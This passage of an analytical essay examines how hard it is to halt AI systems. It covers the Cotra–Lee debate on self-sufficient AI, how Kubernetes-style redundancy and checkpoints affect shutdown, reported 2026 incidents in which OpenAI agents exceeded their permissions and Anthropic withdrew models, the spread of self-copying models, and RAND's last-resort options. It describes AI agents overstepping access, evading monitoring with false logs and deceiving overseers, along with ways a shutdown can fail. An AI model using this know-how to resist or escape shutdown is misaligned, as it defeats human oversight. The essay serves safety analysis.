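This dependence would end with what Cotra calls a *self-sufficient AI population*, a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they rely on, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AI must already be doing the work this requires, so the population would not yet count as self-sufficient if people still ran the power plants, even if AI could run them all.

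In early 2026, Cotra wrote that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee debated these forecasts in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* They disagree more about machines than about how intelligent AI will become. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their control software is poor, as it once was for self-driving cars. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with just the right force, and a human body can work for decades.

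Lee is especially concerned about repairs. A robot is not much use if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. He also cites Starship's small delivery robots, which seemed to work well when he visited them. He expected them to spread quickly, but six years later they were still far from common. Lee suspects that reliability, maintenance costs and thin profits held them back.

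The number of robots matters too. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, they will have made about 10 million in total after ten years and more than 100 million after 14. Cotra speaks of needing millions of bodies, which ten years of doubling could supply. Lee has in mind 100 million or a billion, and expects 10 to 20 years between a good prototype and that many affordable robots. Either number would take longer to reach if the robots wore out quickly.

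Lee also expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job with specialized machines and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than a robot that can do everything. Someone would still have to be at a particular mine in Chile, climb a telephone pole or crawl under a building to connect a cable. These small tasks could keep people essential for a long time, even in a highly automated economy.

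Another problem is knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it's profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out what was missing by trial and error. She also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee accepts that this is possible but says it might take decades.

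For now, early trials of data center robots fit Lee's view better than Cotra's. Changing a cable in a building designed for machines is much easier than repairing a mine, and people still supervise the robots that change cables. But Cotra's forecast depends on how quickly robots improve over ten years, which a few trials in 2026 can't show.

In a later essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the change into stages. An industry reaches *adequacy* when its machines could produce anything at all without people. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output.

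If all humans permanently refused to do any work on chips and power, production would end unless AI had already reached adequacy in those areas, in which case it would only slow down. Cotra thinks AI research is already close to adequacy, but expects chip and power production to take longer because it requires so many physical skills.

### Repairs that nobody thinks to refuse

Dependence on human repair restrains an AI whose plan would remove people, but not one that acts while technicians keep repairing its machines as part of their job. An AI that broke into a power company's network or stole money, for example, would not have to persuade anyone to maintain its hardware. If it rented servers from a cloud company, the company would repair them as part of the service.

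Cotra makes a similar point about much larger plans. She thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while they still needed people for important physical work. Safety measures should therefore not wait until AI is self-sufficient.

M3 would protect people only if they knew they had a reason to refuse. Technicians can't learn that from a broken server, and they may not work for the company that built the model. Someone would have to detect the AI's misbehavior, find out where it was running and convince the site's staff that the warning was genuine.

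Halting an AI system by refusing to maintain it would require enough people to act together. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. That makes it hard for an AI to win over or coerce everyone it needs, but also makes a general refusal hard to organize. A refusal at a single site needs far fewer people, although the operator could replace them with contractors or, eventually, robots.

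If the total fell to thousands or hundreds, Cotra says, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors would become very important. The remaining workers might not need special skills. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which AI directs people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this would take tens of millions of people and hoped they would not put up with it. But Lee considered it possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything.

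People would also have to accept losing other services that run on the same hardware. Suppose a site loses 10% of its remaining machines each year and an AI needs 5% of the original number. If the control plane gives the AI's work priority and moves it to healthy machines, other customers will lose their computing first. The AI will have all the machines it needs until only 5% of the original machines are left, which will take about 28 years.

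Refusing repairs is a slow way to halt an AI system, even when everyone agrees to it. If 10% of the GPUs fail each year, about 99% will still be working after a month. Refusing repairs may be useful against a plan that takes decades, but it would do nothing to stop an attack that takes a week.

A large synchronized training run is more vulnerable. Suppose it uses 1,024 machines with eight GPUs each and has four machines on standby, as in ByteDance's example. If 5% of GPUs fail for good each year, the run will lose a machine about every 21 hours and use up its standbys in under four days. After that it will have to shrink or stop. Refusing to make repairs could therefore hinder an AI that was training a successor much sooner than one that was running a few copies of itself.

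Withholding power or fuel would stop an AI system faster than withholding repairs, and technicians inside the building may be able to switch the machines off. Withholding repairs would matter most if the AI's human allies controlled the building and had their own electricity, but still had to get parts from outside. In an ordinary data center, anyone who knew which machines the AI was using could ask the operator to end its job instead of waiting for the machines to break.

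## Whether redundancy makes a system harder to stop

An operator can usually end an AI's job long before the machines wear out. F2 is the claim that redundancy makes a system harder to stop, because a system that survives the accidental loss of parts also survives attempts to stop it. This is true when people try to stop the system by removing its parts, but mostly false when they send an order through the control plane, because one order can end every copy at once. F3, the claim that people become less able to halt the system, therefore depends on whether they still have control of that plane and are willing to use it.

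### What makes a system hard to unplug

In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Oliver Sourbut describes six properties that can make a system hard to switch off. The system may gain power too quickly for people to react (*rapidity*), or without their noticing (*imperceptibility*). It may have no single point of failure (*robustness*), or stopping it may harm people who rely on it (*dependence*). It may be able to act against anyone who tries to stop it (*defense*), or it may copy itself and grow (*expansionism*). A system with enough of any one of these properties can be very hard to stop. Sourbut leaves aside whether an AI would want to avoid shutdown.

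Robustness makes a system harder to stop because people have to find every part of it and then stop each one. Sourbut says software engineers even plan for someone pulling out a machine's power supply, deliberately or by accident. The same precautions cover both cases, which is the best evidence for F2.

Sourbut saw no clear remedy for robustness and thought that AI systems of the time were not sophisticated enough to build it for themselves. The second judgment is probably out of date. Kubernetes' example file for keeping three copies of a program running is about 20 lines long, and current AI agents can write and use such files.

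When people depend on a system so much that it becomes "too big to fail", stopping it does more damage, and the people who would be harmed have a reason to resist. Sourbut expected dependence to make AI hard to unplug sooner than the other properties would, and thought emotional attachment might matter as much as money. One commenter predicted that switching off such systems would become unthinkable even if everyone agreed that they carried a 1% risk of human extinction. Nobody can test that prediction yet, but the American public would not accept two minutes without electricity in 1931.

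Robustness also leads to dependence, because users of a service that almost never fails have little reason to keep an alternative. People might be able to stop a reliable system easily and still not dare to, so F3 could be true even if F2 were false. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organization that has the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but no workable substitute for it.

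They also point out that redundancy can make a shutdown easier by keeping essential services going. Whether it does depends on what the spare is. Suppose a hospital uses one AI model, with copies at three sites. If the model itself is dangerous, a halt has to include all three copies, which leaves the hospital without a backup. If the hospital keeps a different model or trained staff in reserve, it can switch over and let the halt go ahead.

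### How software replaces a program that someone has killed

Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares automatic replacement to a thermostat. Someone sets a temperature, and the thermostat turns the heating on or off to bring the room closer to it. If someone else opens a window and the room cools, the thermostat turns the heating on.

In Kubernetes, an operator records a *desired state*, such as eight running copies of a program. A *controller*, which is a small program in the control plane, keeps comparing that record with what is actually running and corrects any difference. Suppose an engineer kills one of the eight copies:

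1. The controller counts seven copies, but the record specifies eight.
2. The controller requests another copy.
3. A different part of the control plane finds a server with room.
4. Software on that server starts the new copy.

According to Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet*, the controller replaces copies that end "for any reason". If a server fails or a worried engineer stops a copy, the number of running copies falls and the controller starts a replacement. Kubernetes recommends this arrangement even for a program that needs only one copy.

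If the engineer instead changes the record from eight to zero, the controller finds eight copies too many and ends them all. The same mechanism that restarted the program then keeps it off, because the controller continues to enforce the new number. If someone later starts a stray copy with the same label, the controller adopts it and ends it immediately.

The result therefore depends on exactly what someone changes.

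| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| Kill one of eight copies | The controller starts another |
| Take one copy out of the group to examine it | That copy keeps running and the controller starts another, making nine |
| Lower the number from eight to seven | One copy ends, but not necessarily the suspicious one; other things being equal, it is the newest |
| Set the number to zero | All the copies end |
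| Delete the controller in the usual way | All the copies end |
| Delete only the controller | All the copies keep running, but the control plane no longer replaces any that are lost |

One controller can also manage another. An autoscaler, for example, changes the number of copies that another controller maintains as demand rises and falls. If the autoscaler's minimum is three and an engineer lowers the number to one, the autoscaler raises it again. To keep it at one, the engineer has to change the autoscaler's settings or turn it off.

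Tasks with an end point, such as training runs, work slightly differently. Kubernetes' *Jobs* explains that the software starts a new copy if one fails or someone deletes it, but by default stops after six retries. The waits between retries start at 10 seconds and double each time, so they total about ten minutes. An engineer could eventually end such a job by killing each new copy, but deleting or suspending the job is much simpler. *KEP-2232*, the Kubernetes proposal for the suspend function, specifies that suspending a job ends its running copies and prevents new ones until someone resumes it.

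Some control planes don't restore what they lose. *On building scalable control planes* (All Things Distributed, 2026) describes one for virtual machines that also compares a record with the system's actual state. But if a physical server disappears, it updates the record to match.

### Three routes to a halt

People can order a stop through the control plane, withdraw something the system needs, or physically disconnect the machines. Redundancy affects each method differently.

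Giving an order through the control plane takes about as much effort for 800 copies as for eight, provided that they belong to the same job. Redundancy can even help, because operators often run several copies of the control plane itself so that they can still give orders if one fails. Redundancy among staff can help too. Sourbut mentions the "bus factor", the number of people a bus would have to hit before a team lost essential knowledge. If several people know how to stop a system, it is more likely that one of them will be available when needed.

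The weakness of this route is that it needs a working control plane. According to Kubernetes' *Troubleshooting Clusters*, if the server that receives orders goes down, operators can't stop any programs, but programs that are already running should continue normally. AWS designs its services on the understanding that control planes are more likely to fail than the systems they manage. If that is right, the usual means of halting an AI is less reliable than the machines the AI runs on.

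An order to stop a program can also appear to work when it hasn't. Kubernetes can start some programs from a file on a server's own disk, and the control plane shows only a "mirror" of each one. In iximiuz Labs' *CKA Practice*, a training exercise for administrators, deleting the mirror seems to succeed, but the program keeps running and the mirror comes straight back. To stop the program, someone has to edit or move the file. According to Kubernetes, a deletion can also get stuck, with the copy still listed as "Terminating". The program may already have ended, so an operator would have to check the server.

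When people withdraw a resource, redundancy protects the system only if some of its copies don't need that resource. If eight copies use one password to reach a database, revoking the password cuts off all eight, although a copy that has already signed in may keep its access for a while. If each copy has its own password, someone has to revoke all eight passwords.

Cutting a server's network connection may contain a program without stopping it. The server keeps running its copy, but the control plane can no longer reach the server. After five minutes, Kubernetes treats the copies on that server as lost, and the controller starts replacements elsewhere. The original and its replacement then both run, though the original can't affect anything outside its server. Network blocks may also depend on the control plane. AWS notes that a physical server might not receive a new security rule while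 the control plane is impaired.

Cutting the power has to overcome the batteries and generators that kept Virginia's data centers running in July 2026.

Redundancy also depends on permission to start new copies. Kubernetes can't replace a copy if the job has used up its quota or lacks the necessary permission. An operator could therefore reduce the quota before killing the copies, and the controller couldn't replace them. It also couldn't replace them if there were no spare machines.

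Unplugging a machine is the most certain way to stop it, but it is also the method that redundancy hinders most. More machines take more work to disconnect, and the controller can move lost copies to machines that are still on. The machines may also be far apart. In one speed test of its decoupled training design, Google spread eight groups of chips across four regions of the United States, with one in the Midwest, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and three in the West. Unplugging them all would have required people in each region. The run was about as fast as when all eight groups were in the same place.

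Disconnecting the power does not change the recorded desired state. If the record still specifies eight copies when an electrician restores the power, the software will try to start that many, and the AI could return without anyone having decided that it should.

### Eight replicas and one command

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a Google training design that shows the difference between removing parts of a system and ordering it to stop. In a run with eight learners (groups of chips) and a quorum of one, the synchronizer needs an update from only one learner.

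If someone removes seven of the eight learners, the run continues slowly with an eighth of its computing power. The remaining learner still has the current model, which the others can copy when they return. If the person pauses before removing the last learner, all eight might end up running again.

It is extremely unlikely that accidents would remove all eight. Suppose each learner is down 5% of the time and the failures are independent. The chance that all eight are down at a given moment is:

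**0.05<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.00000000004**

That is about 4 in 100 billion, or roughly a thousandth of a second per year.

This figure depends heavily on the quorum. If the synchronizer needs updates from K of the eight learners, progress on the shared model stops when 9 − K of them are down.

| Quorum | Learners someone must remove to stop progress | Time per year that chance alone would stop it | Orders needed to end the job |
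|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 123 days | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 minutes | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.001 seconds | 1 |

Lowering the quorum protects the run equally well whether learners are lost by accident or removed by people, but it doesn't protect against an order to end the job. In an example from Kubernetes' documentation, deleting a single training job removes all eight of its workers. Google allocates machines to the learners and the synchronizer through its own system, Pathways, which an authorized person could presumably use to end the whole run.

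Real failures aren't independent, so the thousandth of a second is too optimistic. But accidents would still very rarely stop the whole system, which one command does in seconds. Google's simulation supports this. With 1.2 million simulated chips, a run with eight learners was making some progress essentially 100% of the time, compared with 59% for a run with one learner that could shrink and grow.

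An order to end the job is a kind of common-cause failure that operators keep on purpose. They try to remove every accidental event that could stop all eight learners at once, but they have strong commercial reasons to keep the ability to finish a run, change its settings or free the machines for something else. F2 doesn't account for the fact that operators can guard against accidents without giving up the ability to issue commands.

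Losing the synchronizer would also stop all progress on the shared model, but it might not stop the machines. In Google's published algorithm, learners never wait for the synchronizer, so each could go on training its own copy. The synchronizer also keeps the step count that determines when training ends, so without it the learners could in principle continue indefinitely. Google's real software may behave differently, since learners sat idle in a test where the synchronizer had to wait for all eight of them. Either way, every learner would still have a complete copy of the model, so anyone who wanted a halt would be wise to end the job as well.

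### Why checkpoints make a halt cheaper

The strongest reply to F3 is that the engineering that keeps a training run going also reduces how much work is lost when it stops. If a run has gone 30 days without saving its work, halting it throws away a month of computing, possibly over a false alarm. If the operator can save a checkpoint just before the halt and restart in ten minutes, a one-hour halt delays the run by only 70 minutes.

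This affects how much evidence an operator needs before acting. Let C be the cost of a halt, H the harm it would prevent if the danger is real, and p the probability that the danger is real. A halt is worthwhile if:

**p > C ÷ H**

In the example, the checkpoint makes C about 600 times smaller, so halting is justified at a probability of harm about 600 times lower. If the harm would be 100 times as bad as losing a month's work, halting without a checkpoint makes sense only if the harm is at least 1% likely, while with a checkpoint a chance of about 1 in 60,000 is enough.

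Operators also get plenty of practice at restarting runs. Meta's team did so several times a day while training Llama 3. A team with that experience knows it can restart a run, so it should be less afraid of another stop.

There is some evidence against this. ByteDance can restart runs quickly, but it still avoids stopping one just for a non-urgent code change. A safety concern might seem more urgent than a code change, though one that is only a vague suspicion might seem less urgent.

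The reply is also much weaker for inference. A checkpoint saves a training run's progress, but it doesn't keep a service available to users during a halt. Most of the damage from halting a service is lost revenue and harm to customers, which checkpoints don't reduce.

### Why checkpoints also make a halt easier to undo

A halt that loses nothing also preserves the model that caused the alarm. Anyone with permission to resume a suspended Kubernetes job can undo the halt with a single command. Someone who has copied the checkpoint can start the model without that permission on other machines, where the original operator's suspension doesn't apply.

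The saved state may exist in many places. In Google's design, the synchronizer and each learner save to their own directories, so a complete checkpoint of a run with eight learners contains nine copies of the model. Deleting all nine would make a halt much more permanent, but it would also destroy the month of work the checkpoint was meant to protect. An operator who had to delete everything would need much stronger evidence before acting, as they would without a checkpoint.

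How long a halt lasts depends heavily on who controls the checkpoints. If the people who order the halt can also lock these saved copies, they can make it last without losing the saved work. But if a research team that is eager to continue controls them, it may soon restart the system.

Resuming from the newest checkpoint can also bring the problem back. If training made a model deceptive, for instance, the last checkpoint contains the deceptive model. The operator would have to return to a version from before the change, and it might be very hard to tell when the change happened. The further back the operator goes, the more work is lost to the halt.

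Run:ai's *runai suspend* describes a command in a program for sharing GPU clusters. The command stops a job until someone resumes it, but it deletes the job's logs and any data not saved in a shared location, which investigators might want. It also doesn't work for inference, or for jobs that use MPI, a common way of running one program across many servers. Operators would therefore need another method to stop many of the jobs that matter most for halting an AI system.

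Service commitments also give managers a reason to delay a halt. A company that has promised customers 99.99% availability can be down for about 53 minutes a year, so a single one-hour halt would break the promise. A manager who has to choose between a certain breach of contract and a possible danger may well ask for more evidence before halting the system.

Operators sometimes write these commitments into the software. Kubernetes lets them set a "disruption budget", a minimum number of copies that must stay available during maintenance. If the minimum equals the total, staff can't empty any server in the usual way. AKS Learning's *Cluster troubleshooting*, a tutorial on Microsoft's version of Kubernetes, calls blocking by these budgets the most common cause of failed upgrades. An administrator can still delete the whole job, so a budget wouldn't stop someone determined to halt the system.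 But it could easily confuse someone who tried to empty one suspicious server and didn't know about the budget.

On balance, the reply to F3 is convincing for a training run that one company controls. Such a run has few outside users, and its operators often stop it for much less serious reasons. The reply is not convincing for a popular service, where the order to stop may take seconds but the decision to give it could take much longer.

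### When spare parts do protect a system from people

F2 holds when an attempt to stop the system is partial. If the staff at one site switch off their machines and the staff at the other seven don't, the eight-learner run loses an eighth of its power. The same applies if one country orders a shutdown and its neighbors disagree.

Redundancy also keeps a system running when the people trying to stop it fail to coordinate. Suppose that a removed learner returns after ten minutes, on its old machines or on spares, and that people remove one learner every five minutes. No more than two learners will ever be down at once. To have all eight down together, people must remove the last within ten minutes of the first, so eight people who each act as soon as they become worried could achieve less than one person with a list and a telephone.

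F2 is most dangerous when people can no longer trust the control plane. Suppose an intruder, or the AI itself, has obtained an administrator's credentials. The operator sets the number of copies to zero, the intruder sets it back to eight, and the controller starts eight copies, as it was designed to do. The operator can try to revoke the stolen credentials, but that usually means giving another order through the same control plane.

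Redundancy in the control plane also makes a system harder to stop, because a spare takes over if the operator disables one controller. The operator then has to cut off resources and unplug machines, which redundancy makes harder.

The order of shutdown can still make a large difference. If operators start by unplugging the servers that run the AI, the control plane replaces the lost copies elsewhere. If they first shut down every machine that runs the control plane, the existing copies keep running, but no controller can start new ones on other servers. Operators can then switch off the remaining servers one at a time, which would be quick for a model on a single server but very slow for one on thousands. They would also need to know which servers to switch off, and because they could not rely on the control plane's records for that, they might have to cut power to the whole building, including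 its batteries and generators.

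## How long it has taken to stop AI systems, and what spread copies would change

Records of real halts are a direct check on F3, the claim that people become less able to stop AI systems. In two well-documented cases from 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began cutting off their models within hours of an alert or an order. But OpenAI had taken ten days to notice its problem, and took ten more to shut down the last copy. Both companies had access to the machines involved. Copies on other people's machines could be much harder to stop, and a RAND study of three worldwide measures found none likely to be reliable.

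### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

During security tests in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI exceeded their permissions and got into systems at OpenAI and other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A technical report OpenAI published in August gives the dates.

| Date | Event | Days since July 9 |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | The main activity begins | 0 |
| July 13 | The main activity ends | 4 |
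| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident | 7 |
| July 19, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI | 10 |
| July 19, 17:37 UTC | Staff begin stopping the evaluations | 10 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face incident | 11 |
| July 23 | Staff have reported shutting down all work that used the main model's family | 14 |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives | 16 |
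| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down an overlooked checkpoint from the same family | 20 |

OpenAI took ten days to notice the problem and about five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluations. Halving the time to notice would have saved five days, compared with less than three hours for halving the response time. The main activity had ended six days before the alert, so an instant stop on July 19 would not have prevented it. A faster response could only have limited what the agents did that day, when they were active inside OpenAI's own systems.

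Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, after comparing their findings, the two companies realized they might be investigating the same incident.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise with a similar difficulty, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was responsible emerged as a key need. A victim who doesn't know which AI is behind an attack can't tell anyone which one to stop.

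OpenAI also had earlier warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced the activity to one of the security evaluations. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen some of the agents' unauthorized behavior a month before that. Counting from the June alert, OpenAI took 22 days to stop the evaluations, and nearly all of that delay came from misjudging the alert.

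Stopping everything took much longer than stopping the evaluations that had caused the alarm. Staff had reported the whole model family shut down by July 23, but OpenAI stopped the main model's training and inference on July 25. The later step also covered models derived from the main one, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The checkpoint that OpenAI shut down on July 29 had little traffic, so it would have been easy to miss. A company that can overlook a copy in its own facilities during an emergency would probably overlook more copies elsewhere.

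### The 30-minute rule and the August pause

OpenAI has since shifted the burden of proof from pausing an activity to continuing it. Its monitoring systems now examine models' written reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

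Under this rule, staff would have paused the July 19 evaluations by about 1 p.m. UTC, at least four and a half hours earlier than they did. The rule might not have helped on June 27. Staff had attributed that alert to an evaluation OpenAI was running on purpose, which seemed innocent, and they might have cleared it for that reason.

The better monitoring may matter more than the rule. According to OpenAI, its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The actual alert, in July, came six days after the main activity had ended. OpenAI made this assessment in hindsight and made the changes with this incident in mind, so the system might do less well with behavior nobody has seen before.

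A rule like this wastes computing time whenever an alert turns out to be false. Suppose a training run receives one alert a week that staff can't clear in time, and each pause lasts four hours. The run loses 4 of every 168 hours, or 2.4%. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs loses 3–5% of its time to failures and other stalls, so the pauses would cause a loss of the same order as one companies already accept.

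OpenAI is also building systems that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody answered the page within a short time. People would set the conditions for stopping in advance, so stopping an evaluation after a 3 a.m. alert would no longer depend on someone waking up. Another tool under development would find and stop evaluations across the company by agent or type of evaluation, which might have shortened the search that ended on July 29.

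On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. The company used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement.

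Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. It did so partly because of the July incident and partly because it had rated Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in that incident, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's internal policy committed it to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards. According to Axios, OpenAI also delayed Astra's release.

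The pause is evidence against a strong version of F3. A leading developer stopped valuable training for two weeks and accepted new safeguards that add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. Forlini also cites experts' estimates that investigating the incident used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing.

However, OpenAI paused research training, which is the easiest kind of work to pause because no customers are waiting for it. Work on customer products continued. The largest run was apparently still being planned, so postponing it didn't put any unsaved progress at risk.

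### Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to the public, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

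*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says that Anthropic pulled the models "within hours", and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) places the shutdown late that Friday. IsDown's copy of Anthropic's public status notice, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), is timestamped 12:50 a.m. on June 13. Another IsDown listing (2026) indicates that this time is in UTC, in which case it would be 8:50 p.m. Eastern on June 12, about three and a half hours after the letter arrived.

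Anthropic also sold access through cloud companies, which had to revoke it too. According to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), AWS posted a notice 36 minutes after Anthropic's, saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in every region. Neither notice gives the time when the last user lost access, but withdrawing the models, which had reached hundreds of millions of people, seems to have taken an evening.

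The government sent the letter only after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, an administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could turn it into a cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the finding narrow and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Anthropic complied because the letter was legally binding, and Axios reports that ignoring it would have meant penalties.

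The suspension lasted 19 days for most users. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Reopening access through the cloud companies was a separate step.

Ending public access did not necessarily stop every running copy. Anthropic promised in its statement to remove access for users but did not mention shutting the models down inside the company. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 and compared the model's abilities with those of other models, and government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. It is hard to see how they could have done this without running Fable 5 somewhere.

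That did not undermine the government's aim of stopping outsiders from misusing the models, but it would be a serious problem if the model itself were misbehaving. The main model in OpenAI's July incident had never been publicly available, so ending public access would not have affected it.

### The part played by hardware failure

Hardware failure does not appear in the published accounts as a cause of either halt. People gave orders, and working machines carried them out.

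A software failure interrupted OpenAI's agents before their main activity began. Late on July 4, their heavy use of an internal service made it unavailable. Staff restoring it on July 5 found signs that the agents had exceeded their permissions. The staff took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp how significant the agents' behavior was. The evaluations resumed on July 7, two days before the main activity began.

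M2 depends on failures that come in time, and the timing of this one was close to ideal. It stopped the work and showed people that something was wrong, but it gained OpenAI only a few days because the staff treated it as a fault to repair and then carried on.

A broken chip was unlikely to help more than the July 4 outage did, since small systems seldom fail. At the interruption rate of Meta's training job, a single server would have had about a 1% chance of being interrupted during the five days of the main activity. If OpenAI used several hundred servers for the evaluations, a few of them may well have failed, but a failed server would have given staff less reason to suspect the agents than the outage did.

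### Copies on other people's machines

OpenAI ran its own evaluations, and Anthropic could call on cloud companies willing to help. A developer may have neither advantage, even if no model has escaped. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a private copy of a leading model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The license limits what the firm may sell but gives the developer no way to switch the model off. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual.

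In such a case, Colgan and colleagues expect that if the companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. They also warn that the obstacles to a shutdown may not arise independently, because a capable AI could deceive or pressure the people who would give the order, or tamper with the systems that would carry it out.

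Their analysis covers agents that can't quickly set themselves up somewhere else, and they note that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. An agent consists of a model, which needs powerful chips, and an ordinary program that sends requests to the model and acts on the answers, which can run on a laptop. If only the program has moved, the developer can still stop the agent by refusing its requests, but this no longer works once the model itself has been copied.

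Once a model can copy itself, stopping it becomes a race. Suppose each copy starts another every D days on average, and people find and stop each copy S days after it starts. Each copy then leaves behind S ÷ D new ones. If that number is below 1, the copies eventually die out, and the average total, including the original, is:

**total copies = 1 ÷ (1 − S/D)**

If people take 10 days to stop a copy and the AI takes 20 to make one, the total will average two copies. If the AI takes 11 days, the average total rises to 11. If it takes five days, each copy makes an average of two more before people stop it, and the number keeps growing on average until something else limits it. OpenAI took about ten days to notice its agents in its own facilities, with its own logs and staff, so finding copies on strangers' machines could easily take longer.

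Finding nearly every copy may not be enough. A search with a 99% chance of finding each copy has a 92% chance of finding all of them if there are eight, a 37% chance if there are 100, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance if there are 1,000. With 1,000 copies, the search would miss ten on average, and any of those could start the process again.

### What would hold spread copies back

These calculations assume that an AI can always find another suitable machine, which would be hard for a large model. DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up about 900 gigabytes and needs a server with eight high-end GPUs. Most such servers are in data centers, and their owners pay for the electricity and usually have other uses for them. Capacity is also scarce enough that ordinary customers can have trouble finding it.

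Someone also has to pay for the machines. If renting a GPU costs $3 an hour, an eight-GPU server costs about $17,500 a month, and a thousand of them cost $17.5 million a month. An AI could avoid the bill by stealing computing time, but the owner might notice expensive servers running unknown work. Cost therefore limits a large population of copies much more than one or two. The agent in Colgan and colleagues' example extracts payments disguised as consulting fees from its victims, and might easily cover the rent for a few servers.

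Copying the model also takes time, depending on the connection. At 100 megabits per second, a fairly good home connection, 900 gigabytes take 20 hours. At 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a data center, they take 12 minutes. Copying time would thus delay spread to homes and small offices but hardly slow it between data centers.

A large model would run very badly on personal computers, which makes them less useful as a hiding place for an AI, even though they far outnumber data center servers and nobody could inspect them all. If each computer had a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, just holding the 900-gigabyte model would take 29 computers. Each would handle one part of the calculation and pass its result to the next.

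Language models write one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each transfer between homes takes 30 milliseconds, the 29 transfers add up to 0.87 seconds per token. A 1,000-token answer would take about 15 minutes, plus the time for the calculations. The group could raise its total output by working on many requests at once, but an agent that had to wait for each answer before its next step would still be slow.

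The arrangement would also be fragile, as in the margin argument. If each of the 29 computers is switched on and connected 90% of the time, independently of the others, all of them are available only 0.9<sup>29</sup>, or about 5%, of the time. Spare computers would help, but the AI would then have to control more machines and risk more owners noticing. Frequent failure could therefore be a real obstacle to a model split across dozens of homes, although it does little to limit a model on one good server.

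Most of these limits don't apply to smaller models. DeepSeek V4 Flash can run on a workstation with a single GPU, and even smaller models run on ordinary laptops. These smaller models are less capable than the largest models of the same generation, so for now an AI would have to give up some ability to become easy to hide. That protection will weaken if small models keep improving.

Hardware, cost and slow links would probably keep the number of large copies down and give people more time to search, but they would do little to remove a copy that already had a suitable server and a way to pay for it. Investigators could ask a limited number of companies to look for it in data centers, but on personal computers they would have to deal with millions of owners in many countries. The objection in MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, that nobody has the authority to make everyone shut down in time,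 is much stronger for personal computers.

### RAND's three last resorts

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a dangerous AI had spread around the world. It assumes an extreme case, in which the AI threatens humanity or the survival of the US government and can run without human maintainers. Because this AI needs no maintainers, M3 is false from the start. The paper leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centers.

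Vermeer examines an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialized AI as ways to stop an AI system, and concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably. He mainly advises preventing situations that would require them and planning with others before a crisis.

#### Electromagnetic pulse

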